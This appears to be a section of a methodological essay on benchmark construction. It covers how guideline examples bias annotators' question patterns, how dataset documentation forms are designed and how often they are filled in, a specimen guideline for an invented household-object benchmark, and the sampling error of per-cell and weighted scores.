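Guidelines influence writers through their examples as well as their rules. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied the instructions for 14 English text benchmarks. They identified by hand the most common wording in each benchmark's example questions, then searched the finished data for it. On average, 73% of the examples shared one pattern, as did about 61% of the questions crowdworkers wrote. In Quoref, a reading test, about 36% of the examples began "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the finished questions.

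Some of this must come from the task itself, because anyone asking about the duration of an event will tend to write "how long". To separate the influence of the task from that of the examples in the instructions, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write five questions for each of two tasks, with and without examples.

| Task | Pattern in the examples | Share of questions, no examples shown | Share of questions, examples shown |
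|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of events | "How long" | 38% | 68% |
| Who or what a word refers to | "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

The task itself accounts for a good part of the "how long" questions, and the examples added 30 points. The examples also reduced variety, from ten distinct patterns to four in the first task and from nine to five in the second. With only ten writers, the size of the effect is uncertain, but both tasks and the finished benchmarks show the same trend. Longer lists of examples don't seem to help. In five of the 14 benchmarks, workers used the pattern more often than it appeared in the examples, and four of those five had more examples than average.

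The effect on scores was modest. The smaller of two versions of T5, a language model, averaged 56.4 on questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. The larger averaged 54.8 and 53.4. Questions that follow the pattern may also simply be easier.

Examples can influence questions about pictures in the same way. CVQA's guidelines encourage counting questions, but none of their 26 example questions asks for a count. Sixteen begin with "What", and seven directly ask what something is called. Romero and colleagues report that most questions in the finished set are also "what" questions, although that would probably be true without the examples. SEA-VL's list of salient subjects could steer writers towards temples and costumes. ObjectNet guarded against this kind of influence by describing each object in words, without a picture. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each writer a different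 small random sample from a growing pool of accepted questions, and checking for repeated patterns during collection.

### Forms for describing a dataset

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a form like the data sheets for electronic components. Makers must state whether the dataset contains all possible instances or is a sample. If it is a sample, they must identify the larger set and say whether the sample represents it, for example in geographic coverage, and how they checked. If the sample isn't representative, they must explain why. They must also describe the sampling strategy, including any probabilities. Gebru and colleagues want makers to read these questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

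The form has two loopholes. The first is that a maker can answer that the dataset contains all possible instances, and then need not say more on the point. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard object that any dataset is a sample of some larger set, and want makers to name the population, the purpose and the sense in which they use "representative". The second is that the question about subgroups and their shares comes after a line that lets makers skip ahead if the data don't relate to people. The makers of a benchmark of stoves and soap can therefore leave out the only answer that would show how they divided it up.

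Several later forms are specifically for evaluations. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) has authors describe and justify how they selected a benchmark's problems and discuss how convenience sampling affects their conclusions. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, distinguish source users, whose content and judgments go into a benchmark, from target users, whose needs the scores are supposed to reflect. Their checklist has a field for each group, but none for the share of questions in each stratum or for the weights.

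People often leave dataset documentation forms blank. According to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), 71.5% of 6,758 shared datasets had no descriptive card. In a sample of 321 cards, 68% had some content in the general description, but only 17% had any in the section on dataset creation. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 7,433 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

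The design of a hosting site's upload form seems to have a large effect on what dataset creators document. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compares four hosting sites. Every dataset on Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository had summary statistics, which those sites' forms have a place for, while none on Hugging Face did. Nearly all datasets on Hugging Face and UCI had links to papers that use the data, while none on Kaggle or OpenML did. Adding a "sampling frame" field to the upload form might therefore do more to improve documentation than another set of recommendations.

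Nayeem and Rafiei audited the documentation of 16 resources: 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. All 16 gave the origin of their content in a form that outsiders could inspect. All 16 also mentioned whom or what the results were for, but none did so in a form that outsiders could inspect. That standard is high, since a sentence in a paper doesn't meet it. Nine included some information about the annotators.

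Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figure in *Evaluation Cards*. They built a site that combines published information about 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark had three of the site's 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). This figure probably understates how much the papers document. Many of the fields come from a form called a benchmark card, and only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching card, so the median benchmark has none. Its paper may well describe the sampling in detail that the site's software never collected.

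*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) describes a system that writes benchmark cards automatically, because filling them in by hand takes too long for most teams. Gebru and colleagues argued against automation because they wanted the questions to make dataset creators think. They seem to be right about sampling, since software can copy a quota from a paper but can't recover one that nobody wrote down.

### A specimen guideline

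The guideline below is for an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions about household objects, with 100 questions for each combination of five regions and two bands of commonness.

1. The score is for photographs that adults take of objects in their own homes in South Asia, East Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America. Shops, streets, workplaces and homes in other regions are outside it.
2. Contributors come from a random survey of households in each region. Use only photographs that you take yourself, at home, for this project.
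3. An object is common in your region if at least half of the surveyed households own one, and less common if 5% to 50% do. Use the list for your own region. A rice cooker may be in different bands in different lists.
4. Each region needs 100 questions about common objects and 100 about less common ones. Stop when a cell is full.
5. Photograph the object where you find it. Don't tidy up or look for a better example.
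6. Ask for the object's name. The answer key must contain every name in use in your region. A true but broader name, such as "pot" for a pressure cooker, gets no point, but markers record it as "too general" and keep it apart from wrong answers.
7. Write a second, plain question about the same picture, on number, colour or position. These questions form a control set and don't count towards the 1,000.
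8. Don't try questions out on a model. Two people from your region check each picture, and the team publishes their votes. It rejects a picture only if neither can tell what the object is.
9. Write no more than five questions for the main set. The examples you see are a random draw from accepted questions, so other writers will see different ones.
10. The team publishes accuracy for all ten cells. The headline score weights regions by population, and gives common objects 80% and less common ones 20%, in line with contributors' diaries of what they handled in a day.

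Rule 6 matters because scoring software can mark a correct answer wrong over its spelling or format. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to DROP, a reading benchmark, and changed only the spelling or the format of a date or time. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%, though the test was small, with a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. An answer key that lists "aubergine" but not "brinjal" would cause the same problem in India.

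Rule 3 is the most expensive to follow because it requires a survey in every region before anyone takes a photograph. A cheaper version would be to ask contributors which objects on a list they own, much as was done for ObjectNet, and to accept that the contributors aren't typical of their neighbours.

### What 100 questions per cell can show

If a model's true accuracy is p and the questions are independent draws, the standard error of its score on n questions is

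√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 80% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The gap between two such cells has a standard error of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

| Score | Questions | Standard error | Standard error of the gap between two such scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 100 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| One region | 200 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| One band of commonness | 500 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
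| Whole set | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

A gap between two cells is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least about 11 points, twice its standard error. That threshold is too low for comparing the best and worst of the ten cells, which would differ by about 12 points on average even if the model were equally good everywhere. To detect a true 5-point gap between two chosen cells four times out of five, the team would need about 1,000 questions in each cell, as many as the whole benchmark has.

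Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models answer the same questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20 of the 100 questions in a cell, the gap in their accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

The limit in rule 9 guards against the clustering that made CVQA's country scores imprecise. With the same assumed ρ of 0.05, five questions per writer raise a cell's standard error from 4.0 to 4.4 points. If two people wrote all the cell's questions, it would be 7.4 points. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed.

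The whole-set error of 1.3 points accounts only for random sampling, not for the choice of weights.

| Region | Common objects | Less common objects |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 94% | 82% |
| East Asia | 92% | 78% |
| Latin America | 90% | 76% |
| South Asia | 86% | 64% |
| Africa | 84% | 54% |

The plain average of the ten cells is 80.0%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. With the weights in rule 10 and rough population figures, the score is 84.3%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gap is more than three times the plain average's standard error. If one paper reported 84.3% and another reported 80.0%, and neither gave its weights, a reader would reasonably conclude that one team had a better model.

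A company that sells only in Africa, and whose customers ask about both bands equally often, can calculate a score of 69% from the last row, but not from either average.
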